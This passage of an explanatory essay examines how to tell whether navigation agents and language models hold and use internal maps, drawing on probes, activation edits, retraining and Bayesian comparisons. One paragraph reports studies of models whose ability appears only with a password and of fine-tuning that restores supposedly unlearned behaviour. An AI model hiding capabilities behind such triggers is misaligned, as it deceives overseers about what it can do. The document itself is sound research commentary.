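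Some philosophers would say that holding the information is enough. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition of explaining representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation. However, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that the view also makes a person's heart rate a representation of how excited they are. Processing also cannot add information, so a raw recording of everything an agent sensed contains at least as much about the building as any map made from it. By this standard, an agent that merely stored the recording would be as competent as one that had worked out the map.

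A stricter version requires the information to be in a usable format, which researchers usually test with a linear probe. But whether a format is usable depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues give the example of an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its contents only for someone who has the key. The courier's map is like a file that the researchers can decrypt but the courier can't.

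Millière and Rathkopf understand competence as a computational capacity, which requires more than information. They say interference from another mechanism is one thing that can mask such a capacity. For example, a network that learns addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, can develop a general method and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier interfere until further training removes them. Similarly, an agent might have a working planner and a strong habit of taking the old corridor, in which case disabling the habit would reveal the planner. The courier has no planner that works on its map, so removing interference would not reveal one.

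### What the agent would do if it tried

Philosophers have often analysed abilities as conditionals, so that saying a person can do something means they would succeed if they tried. In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, Kittle (2023) examines why the well-known Lehrer-Chisholm objection to this analysis is so powerful. The objection is that someone may be unable to try. A person with a severe phobia of tunnels would get through one if they tried, but if they can't bring themselves to try, it seems wrong to say that they can do it.

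It isn't obvious what trying means for a network, but one option is to define it by what best explains the network's behaviour. If an agent's route changes when a researcher moves the food or closes a door, but not when the researcher repaints a wall, then the agent is, in a minimal sense, trying to reach the food. It is capable of the trip if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. This definition also excludes beaconing, because an agent that beacons follows the lamp and not the food. To find such conditions, researchers may vary the prompt, the starting position or the time for planning, but not the weights, because changing those produces a different network.

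The specialist has the same problem as the person with the phobia. It would probably reach the library if it planned a route there, but no instruction so far has made it plan one. Researchers might find an instruction that works, such as the library's position in the code that the policy uses for practised rooms, which would mean that the specialist was capable all along.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By this definition, the quick learner's capability was latent if it keeps the demonstrations in memory and its weights stay fixed, but absent if the demonstrations alter its weights, even if the agent takes exactly the same routes in both cases. That seems to make too much depend on where an agent stores ten examples. The Sokoban network is also hard to classify,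 because it solved larger boards after researchers strengthened some of its weights, yet that change taught it nothing about any board.

### Information that the agent uses

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activity represents a property: the activity carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform a task, and the activity can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

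Harding's test for whether a policy uses a map is to selectively erase the map from the policy's memory. Nobody knows how the policy reads its own memory, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for that process. The erasure has to reduce what every plausible and successful probe can decode.

An agent misrepresents a door if its memory has the door open when it is shut, and the agent walks up to it for that reason. The courier can't make this mistake, because an error in its map would mislead the researchers who read it but would not affect the courier's route. The map also doesn't count as the courier's representation under the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory. Shea explains representation in terms of internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correspondence, and interact in internal processes that serve a task or function. The map corresponds to the building,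 but no process that guides the courier uses it.

Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so the specialist's map would represent the building for trips to the practised rooms but not for trips to the library. Yetman (2025) objects in *Representation in large language models* that a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. On Yetman's account, we can say that the specialist has one map of the whole building and a policy that can use it for only some destinations.

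Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because the same map can produce success or failure depending on how someone reads it. A walker who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. An agent that read its map this way in the eight-arm maze would go south-west whenever the food was north-east. It would fail every time, but the regularity of its errors would be good evidence that it knew where the food was.

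| What competence requires | Specialist | Quick learner, before the demonstrations | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the information in a usable format | Yes | Yes | Yes, for an outside reader |
| Succeeding under some conditions with the same weights | For practised rooms | Only if demonstrations in memory are enough | No |
| Using the information to navigate | For practised rooms | No | No |

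The verdict on the courier could change if we count the second agent as part of the system. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a philosophical argument that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of their cognitive system. They add that a language model may lack a capability that appears once it is combined with external software. The courier isn't competent alone, but it and its reader can navigate together, so the pair is competent.

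### When does retraining create the competence?

Retraining can bring out an ability an agent already had, teach it a new one, or do both. Researchers can tell which most easily when they know what the agent could do beforehand. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) cites experiments on language models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. A little fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) revealed the locked ability. Other researchers used a few steps of fine-tuning to restore unwanted behaviour that models had supposedly unlearned.

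With a navigation agent, we can compare the information in the demonstrations with the information the agent uses afterwards. Suppose the building has 30 doorways, each equally likely to be open or shut, and the ten demonstrations reveal the state of eight. If the quick learner then plans routes that correctly account for the other 22 without exploring further, it must have stored their states earlier, because the chance of guessing all 22 correctly is 1 in 2²², or about one in four million.

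The demonstrations could still have taught the agent how to read the map. Baker and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for a new purpose requires only that the model contain the right information in a usable format, even if it never used that information. Fast learning is therefore better evidence that the agent had a map than that it could already plan with one.

Researchers can limit how many weights the retraining may change, which leaves less room to build a new planner. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* found that the fraction of weights changed was critical for reliably identifying hidden behaviours. Researchers should also give the same demonstrations to an agent that learned a different building. If that agent does just as well, the demonstrations were enough without the stored map.

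Prior knowledge also comes in degrees. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) taught a language model the identifiers of medical terms and found that its learning depended strongly on what it had already partly encoded. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate teaching from elicitation, but any cut-off in the number of demonstrations would be arbitrary.

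It is more useful to report how many rounds of retraining an agent needed and how many a similar agent without the map needed. If the quick learner needs ten and the agent without the map needs 10,000, the stored map made nearly all of that retraining unnecessary. If the courier needs 8,000, retraining created most of its ability to navigate, even though a probe could decode its map from the start.

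### Can any failure be explained away?

The distinction between competence and performance seems to make claims about maps impossible to refute. Someone who believes that an agent has a map can always explain a failed shortcut test by saying that the agent didn't notice the opening, wasn't motivated or got confused. If a probe finds nothing, they can ask for a more powerful one.

Naming a possible excuse isn't enough to make this objection serious. Under Millière and Rathkopf's criteria, a genuine auxiliary demand has to make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the competence in question. Their example is testing whether language models are sensitive to grammar. Models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to a correct and an incorrect sentence than when researchers ask them which sentence is better. Answering questions about grammar is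 a separate skill, so failing at it doesn't show that a model is insensitive to grammar.

An experiment can check whether a factor makes performance worse. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) tests models on a task without help, then with correct information about the steps the task depends on, and then with false information about those steps. Suppose a navigation agent takes the shortcut on 20% of trials, and someone defending its competence says it doesn't notice that the passage is open. The researcher adds a signal that the passage is open. If the agent now takes the shortcut on 80% of trials, the defender was probably right about most of the failures. If it takes the shortcut on only 22%, the defender needs another explanation. The researcher should also give the signal to an agent known to have no map, in case the signal alone attracts agents to the passage.

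Each time researchers remove a suspected obstacle and the agent still fails, we should be less confident that it has a map it can use. Suppose we begin with even odds, and that removing an obstacle would produce a pass 60% of the time if the agent has such a map and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A failure then multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. After three independent failures, the probability of a usable map falls to 8%. To test the claim that the agent merely holds the information, researchers can limit in advance which probes they will try.

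It is harder to decide whether a factor is independent of the competence. Language models get worse at analogies between strings of letters when researchers scramble the alphabet. One team concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without tools. The teams disagree about whether counting positions is part of the ability to reason by analogy.

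The courier raises the same difficulty. If competence means having the information, then planning is a separate skill, and the courier is competent but can't show it without a planner. If competence means navigating by the map, then it includes planning, and the courier isn't competent. No experiment can settle which definition is right, because people who disagree about it can still agree about everything the courier stores and does.

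### Choosing a definition for the question

To predict what a frozen agent will do when a door opens, we need to know what its policy uses. The courier will behave like an agent without a map. If users can change the prompt or the way they specify a goal, we need to know what the agent can do under all the conditions they might create. The specialist may then be more capable than its first test suggested.

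A map that the policy ignores now still matters if the agent will be trained further. Two agents that fail the same shortcut test can perform very differently after ten demonstrations if only one of them already had a map. A developer who wants to know what an agent could soon learn should look for decodable maps and measure how quickly the agent learns to use them.

The same distinction applies to explanations. Baker and colleagues say that usable information supports an account of how a system could produce its behaviour, but that an account of how it actually does so requires evidence that the system uses the information. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly distinguish weak and strong senses of having a world model. A system has one in the weak sense if a probe can decode the state of the world from it. The strong sense also requires the model to be coherent, affect behaviour and support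 generalisation to new situations. The courier has a world model only in the weak sense, while the specialist comes close to the strong sense but can't generalise to new destinations.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the agent uses its map. A robot vacuum cleaner that stored a map but never used it would clean no better than one without a map, but anyone who copied and decoded its memory would have a floor plan of the house.

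## What should be concluded when behaviour and probes disagree?

Under any definition of competence, an agent can fail a test even though a probe can decode the knowledge needed to pass, or pass even though the probe cannot decode it. These disagreements are easiest to interpret in tasks where researchers know exactly what the agent has to keep track of.

### Tasks with a known hidden state

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained small recurrent networks on tasks of this kind. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states and a fixed rule for how each symbol changes its state. In the simplest one, called parity, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. With probability one half, the agent chooses the next symbol at each step, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol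 but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in a winning state, which in parity means an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

These tasks are not spatial. The state is also more like a position than a map, since it corresponds to knowing which room you are in, not how the rooms connect. But the researcher can calculate the best possible play and check at every step whether the network encodes the true state. Allchin made four measurements:

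- *Normalised reward* is the agent's success rate divided by the best possible rate. In parity, a perfect agent always wins if it controls the last symbol and wins half the time if it doesn't, so the best rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play wins half the time and scores 0.5/0.75, or 0.67.
- The *state probe* is a linear probe that reads the current state from the network's activity. Its "recovery" is (accuracy − baseline)/(1 − baseline), where the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If the baseline is 50% and the probe is right 75% of the time, recovery is 0.5.
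- *Supervised capacity* is how well the same kind of network tracks the state when researchers train it directly to do so.
- The *intervention* pushes the activity towards a different state, to see whether the agent's next choice changes as the automaton's rules predict.

Allchin uses these measurements to distinguish two kinds of failure. In a perception gap, the network could encode the state, but the trained agent does not encode it well. In a planning gap, the state is decodable, but the agent still earns much less reward than it could. Reward alone does not distinguish them. On nine tasks, the agents fell at least 25 percentage points short of the best possible reward, but the probe's advantage over guessing ranged from 3 to 65 points.

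Whether the agents encoded the state depended heavily on the training algorithm. With A2C, a basic reinforcement-learning method, agents scored 0.66 on parity, no better than random play, and the probe did hardly better than guessing. With PPO, a stronger method, they scored 0.79 and the probe beat guessing by 13 points. On a task that requires tracking a remainder after division by three, switching from A2C to PPO raised the score from 0.51 to 0.96 and the probe's advantage over guessing from 2 points to 34. Training with A2C for five times as long worked almost as well as switching to PPO on the remainder task but didn't help on parity. The same kind of network tracked the state perfectly when trained with supervision, so these were failures of training. Testing only the A2C agents would therefore have justified concluding that they did not encode the state, but not that such networks can't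 learn to.

The structure of the task mattered too. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same state. A ring of rooms where an agent can only step clockwise or anticlockwise is a permutation automaton. A corridor with closed ends is not, because an agent that keeps walking east reaches the east wall wherever it started. An agent that has lost track of its position can therefore recover it in the corridor but not in the ring.

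Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 new automata, five runs for each. Recovery below 0.5 counted as a perception gap, which occurred on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the other 50. A nonlinear probe gave nearly the same classification, and the share of permutation automata that failed stayed between 75% and 87% as the cut-off moved between 0.3 and 0.7. The reason may be that the reward carries too little information about early choices. In parity, a single random symbol later in the sequence makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward no longer depends on what the agent chose before it. Allchin proved a version of this for agents that do not react to later symbols, but did not show that it explains how the trained agents failed.

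Allchin's counts can fill in the four possible outcomes of a test, taking a normalised reward of at least 0.85 as a pass.

| | State decodable | State not decodable |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 26 | 2 |
| **Fail** | 21 | 104 |

Agents rarely earned high reward without encoding the state, so a pass was good evidence that the agent encoded it. Concluding from a failure that the agent lacked the state would have been wrong for 21 of 125 automata (17%). The error rate was about 9% for permutation automata and about 40% for the others, so how strongly a failure suggests that the state is missing depends on the task.

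We can't apply these rates to shortcut tests. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata and excluded tasks that random play could solve. The tasks also had no cue, such as a lamp over the food, that would let an agent succeed without keeping track of anything.

The planning gaps come closest to the case of an agent that has a map and fails. In one task, the agent wins if the last four symbols are 1000. The probe beat guessing by 62 points, but the agents scored only 0.41. In a similar task with the ending 101, Allchin intervened on the activity of agents from five training runs. Their choices changed as predicted 4% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 7% for random pushes of the same size. Three of the five runs beat the random level. Some of these agents used the state to some extent and still played badly, so a planning gap does not show that a policy ignores what it encodes.

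Allchin also ran a small trial with language models. During training on a seven-state task, one copy of Qwen2.5-3B fell to 6% of the best possible reward, well below random play. A probe still decoded the state from its activity with 78% accuracy, where guessing would score at most 20%. But the probe scored 87% on the model before any training on the task, so the state was decodable without the model having learned to play.

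### Right moves on the wrong map

An agent that makes a wrong move may be following an inaccurate map, as some people in Wilson and Wilson's virtual maze may have done. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by scoring an agent's moves against both the true layout and the map decoded from the agent's activity.

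The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI with downloadable weights. At each step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves towards a goal. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. The agent never had to remember the layout, so the experiment tested whether it used the information it was given and was not a shortcut test.

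Before the model began to reason, a nonlinear probe could identify the contents of about 70% of the squares. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, while a linear probe reached 39.1%. The decoded maps marked several squares near the true positions as the agent or the goal, and missed many walls. But the single best guesses for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. Such a map shows the direction of the goal better than the route, so it is weak evidence that the model represented the layout in enough detail to plan.

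The model also made mistakes that had little to do with the layout. In some grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key on 17% of trips, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards the key, though it made few wrong moves in total. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key on 67% of trips. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A model could fail a shortcut test for the same reason if the old route contained an attractive object.

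Arghal and colleagues scored moves against the decoded map by placing the agent and the goal at their most likely positions according to the probe, then calculating the shortest route. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate representations explain a substantial share of the failures.

They also report how many moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid. Their percentages imply the following for every 1,000 moves:

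| | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the true grid | 27 | 213 |
| Of these, right on the decoded map | 13 | 128 |
| Wrong on the decoded map | 99 | 215 |
| Of these, right on the true grid | 86 | 131 |

On the small grids, the decoded map accounts for 13 mistakes but makes 86 good moves look like mistakes, so the true grid describes the model's behaviour much better. On the largest grids, the two describe it about equally well. The 57.9% is therefore not enough to show that the model was acting on the map that the probe decoded.

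Probe errors could produce this agreement by accident. Suppose the goal is up and to the left, and the model encodes this correctly but steps right towards a useless key. If the probe wrongly places the goal on the right, the step looks like a correct move based on a wrong map. Accidental agreement is especially likely in open grids, where two of the four moves are often equally good. This may partly explain why 88.4% of wrong moves were correct on the decoded map in grids with few walls, compared with 37.4% in mazes without loops.

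The probe's errors might also be related to the model's next move. Another probe, using the same activity from before the model had reasoned, correctly predicted its first move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If activity before a move to the right resembles activity when the goal is on the right, the probe will tend to misplace the goal in the direction of the move. The decoded map would then match the move because the probe had partly decoded the planned move.

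Probe errors can hide real agreement too. If the model has an accurate map but the probe puts the agent one square too far left, a good move may look wrong. Arghal and colleagues tried to allow for this by considering the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But this is bound to happen to some extent, because a longer list of positions makes more moves count as right. A fairer comparison would score the same moves on true maps with random errors of the same size added. The agreement would be evidence about the model's own map only if the decoded maps did better than these altered maps.

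Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, handled the uncertainty differently in a follow-up with the same model. They used all the probabilities from the probe, together with an estimate of how much the model values each state, and calculated

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Suppose the probe gives a 60% chance that the agent is in a square where left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, and a 40% chance that it is in a square where the values are reversed. Left has an expected value of 0.6 and right 0.4, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.2. In the experiment, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, so the model's choices apparently became more consistent with what it represented. This happened even though the probe's accuracy in locating the agent fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

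The estimated values are a weak point in this calculation. The researchers inferred them from the model's choices, and the estimates predicted only 29.2% of its choices in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% after. Errors in those estimates may account for some of the gap.

Three cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model tried to walk into a wall, but when the researchers asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly said that the way was blocked. The model could therefore work out the relevant fact, but we don't know whether it had done so when it chose the move, because the question may have prompted a check that it would not otherwise have made.

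### Reading a failed intervention

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by swapping its activity between grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. When they swapped a single layer, the move never changed in 456 attempts. Swapping all the layers at once changed the move, but only when they made the swap at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. In another 144 attempts, the right move was the same in both grids, and the swap never changed the model's move.

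The single-layer results are weak evidence that the model doesn't use its map, because the original grid was still in the prompt and the unedited layers still contained information about it. The successful swaps don't show much about the map either. Replacing everything the model has computed from the text of the grid is close to giving it a different grid, and replacing everything just before the answer may simply replace the decision.

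Okcu and colleagues had similar difficulties. Pushing the model's internal activity towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Changing the model's written reasoning worked much better. When the researchers inserted the beginning of its reasoning from another decision, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had chosen in that other decision, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the current one. A model that reasons in writing can reread its own text at every step, so an edit to its internal activity may have little effect while the text still points to the old move. Okcu and colleagues state that their results do not show that the represented information goes unused.

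A different kind of edit can reverse the conclusion. Luo, Pan and colleagues (*Represented but Not Used*, 2026) studied three language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, in 5-by-5 grids where the models saw only the neighbouring squares but received a written list of everything seen so far. They trained a linear probe to read the model's distance from the goal after each possible move, taking known obstacles into account. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2%.

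Pushing the activity along the probe's direction had little effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then measured how the activity changed when they marked a square in the prompt as blocked instead of free, and fitted new directions to those changes. Pushing along these directions shifted the choices more consistently, especially in the later layers. When they used the probe to select a move and the new directions to encourage it, success on 100 test grids rose from 14% to 30% for the weakest model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 59% to 68% for the third model.

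If Luo and colleagues had tried only the probe's direction, they might have concluded that distances to the goal did not influence the policy. Their later results show that related changes in activity can influence the policy, but not that the models normally use the distances the probe decoded, because the probe selected the moves from outside.

Some edits work very well. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi model's internal position to another intersection next to the destination, the model chose the right move from the new position in 93.0% of 200 cases. It never chose that move without the edit, and it did so in 8.0% of cases with randomly chosen intersection features. A null result would be much more informative if it came from this method on a similar model, because the method is known to be able to succeed.

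### A calculation with three hypotheses

We can combine these kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have no map, a map that its policy does not use, or a map that its policy uses. The researchers give it a cue-conflict test, in which following a cue leads the wrong way, then try to decode a map and finally edit it. These are illustrative chances of each result:

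| Result | No map | Map unused | Map used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the cue-conflict test | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probe decodes a map | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Edit changes the route as predicted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent fails the test and the probe decodes a map. If the two results are independent under each hypothesis, we multiply their probabilities:

- no map: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- map unused: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
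- map used: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Dividing each product by their total, 1.26, gives the first row of the next table. The other rows come from the same calculation.

| Evidence | No map | Map unused | Map used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, map decodable | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Fails, map decodable, edit has no effect | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Fails, map decodable, edit works | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Passes, no map decodable | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

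Failing the shortcut test suggests that an agent either has a map it doesn't use or has no map, but the test doesn't distinguish between these. If a probe can decode a map from the agent, an unused map is the most likely explanation. The probe doesn't show whether the policy uses the map, so editing the map provides another check. An unused map remains three times as likely as no map whatever the edit shows, because only the probe helps distinguish those two cases.

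Even a successful edit leaves a 43% chance that the policy does not use a map, because the failed test still counts against a map and an edit can change behaviour without one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts their singing, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Suddenly silencing the region also disturbs other parts of the brain, so the effect exaggerates the region's role in singing.

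When an agent passes a cue-conflict test but the probe decodes no map, it is almost equally likely that the agent has no map or that it uses one the probe missed. A probe can miss a lot. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a language model that chose competently between two actions, while a probe failed to decode the path it had not chosen. A baseline that used only seven features of the prompt and the model's choice, with no access to the model's activity, scored 19.5% on this task, while the probe scored 2.0%. In the example, passing a second, independent cue-conflict test would raise the probability of a used map from 0.50 to 0.89.

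The conclusions depend on the assumed chances. If an edit succeeds in only 20% of agents that use their maps, a null result lowers the probability that the agent uses a map only from 0.14 to 0.13, not to 0.04. A rate that low is plausible, since so many single-layer swaps had no effect. Researchers could estimate these chances by trying the same test, probe and edit on agents whose strategies they already know, such as a planner and a beaconing agent they built themselves.

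### When the evidence shares a fault

As with repeated choices in the eight-arm maze, the results may not be independent. The second factor then has to take the first result into account:

P(fails and edit has no effect | map used) = P(fails | map used) × P(edit has no effect | fails, map used)

An agent that uses its map may fail the shortcut test only because new openings in the maze confuse it. If researchers then edit its memory in the same maze, it will probably ignore the edit too. If the chance of a null result after a failure is 0.9 instead of 0.2 for such an agent, the null result is equally likely under all three hypotheses, and their probabilities stay at 0.21, 0.64 and 0.14.

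A fault shared by the test and the probe can also make their agreement look more convincing than it should. If the agent passes the test and the probe decodes a map, the chance that there is no map is 4% under the original figures. Suppose, however, that the researchers overlooked a second cue at the goal. An agent without a map could pass by following that cue, and a probe could decode a plausible map from the agent's record of it. If the probe succeeds with 90% of the agents that pass this way, the chance of no map rises to 10%.

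Philosophers of science have studied this problem in general. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, treat the reliability of a source as a separate factor that influences every report from it. Two favourable reports may agree because the hypothesis is true or because the source is biased. They show that two different experiments don't always provide stronger support than the same experiment repeated. Whether they do depends partly on how informative the experiment would still be if it were biased. Claveau and Grenier call the principle that varied evidence gives stronger support, at best, an "exception-prone" rule of thumb.

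Researchers running shortcut tests should choose experiments that would go wrong for different reasons. Repeating the intervention in the original maze, where nothing has changed to confuse the agent, would help more than adding a second intervention in the rebuilt maze. Similarly, it would be more useful to test the probe with every visible cue removed than to add a second probe that could rely on the same cue as the first.

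### What to claim in the meantime

Researchers often have to report results before they have all three kinds of evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues find that most evidence about the abilities of agents built on language models is behavioural, and that there are few studies of what these agents represent and whether they use it. The table lists what a researcher could try next for each pattern of results, and what it would be safe to say in the meantime.

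| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next experiment | Claim for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the test, map decodable | The policy ignores the map; the agent has another reason to keep to the old route; the probe computes the map itself | Remove the other reasons one at a time; probe untrained networks; edit the map | The agent's activity contains information about the layout |
| Fails, map decodable, edit has no effect | The policy ignores the map; the edit misses the part that matters; other copies restore the original | Check that the edit lasts; try a method that has worked on a similar agent | These edits gave no evidence that the policy uses the map |
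| Fails, map decodable, edit works | The policy uses the map on other trips; the test confuses the agent; the edit acts directly on the next move | Make the test less unfamiliar; check that the edit changes whole routes | This information can guide the agent's route under some conditions |
| Passes, no map decodable | The agent follows a cue or a goal vector; the probe looks for the wrong description; the weights store the layout | Add a known dead end on the direct route; try other probes and layers | The agent can take this shortcut, by an unknown method |
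| Passes, map decodable, edit has no effect | The agent passes by a simpler strategy; the edit fails | Run a test in which the map and the simpler strategy lead to different routes | The agent takes the shortcut and encodes the layout, but the two may be unrelated |
| Moves wrongly on the true layout but correctly on the decoded map | The agent follows an inaccurate map; the probe makes mistakes; the probe reads the planned move | Compare with maps that contain random errors; correct the error in the agent's activity | The moves are consistent with the decoded map |
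| Describes the layout correctly but acts against it | The question prompts a check that the agent did not make before acting; something else attracts the agent | Ask the question just before the agent chooses | The agent can work out the layout when asked |
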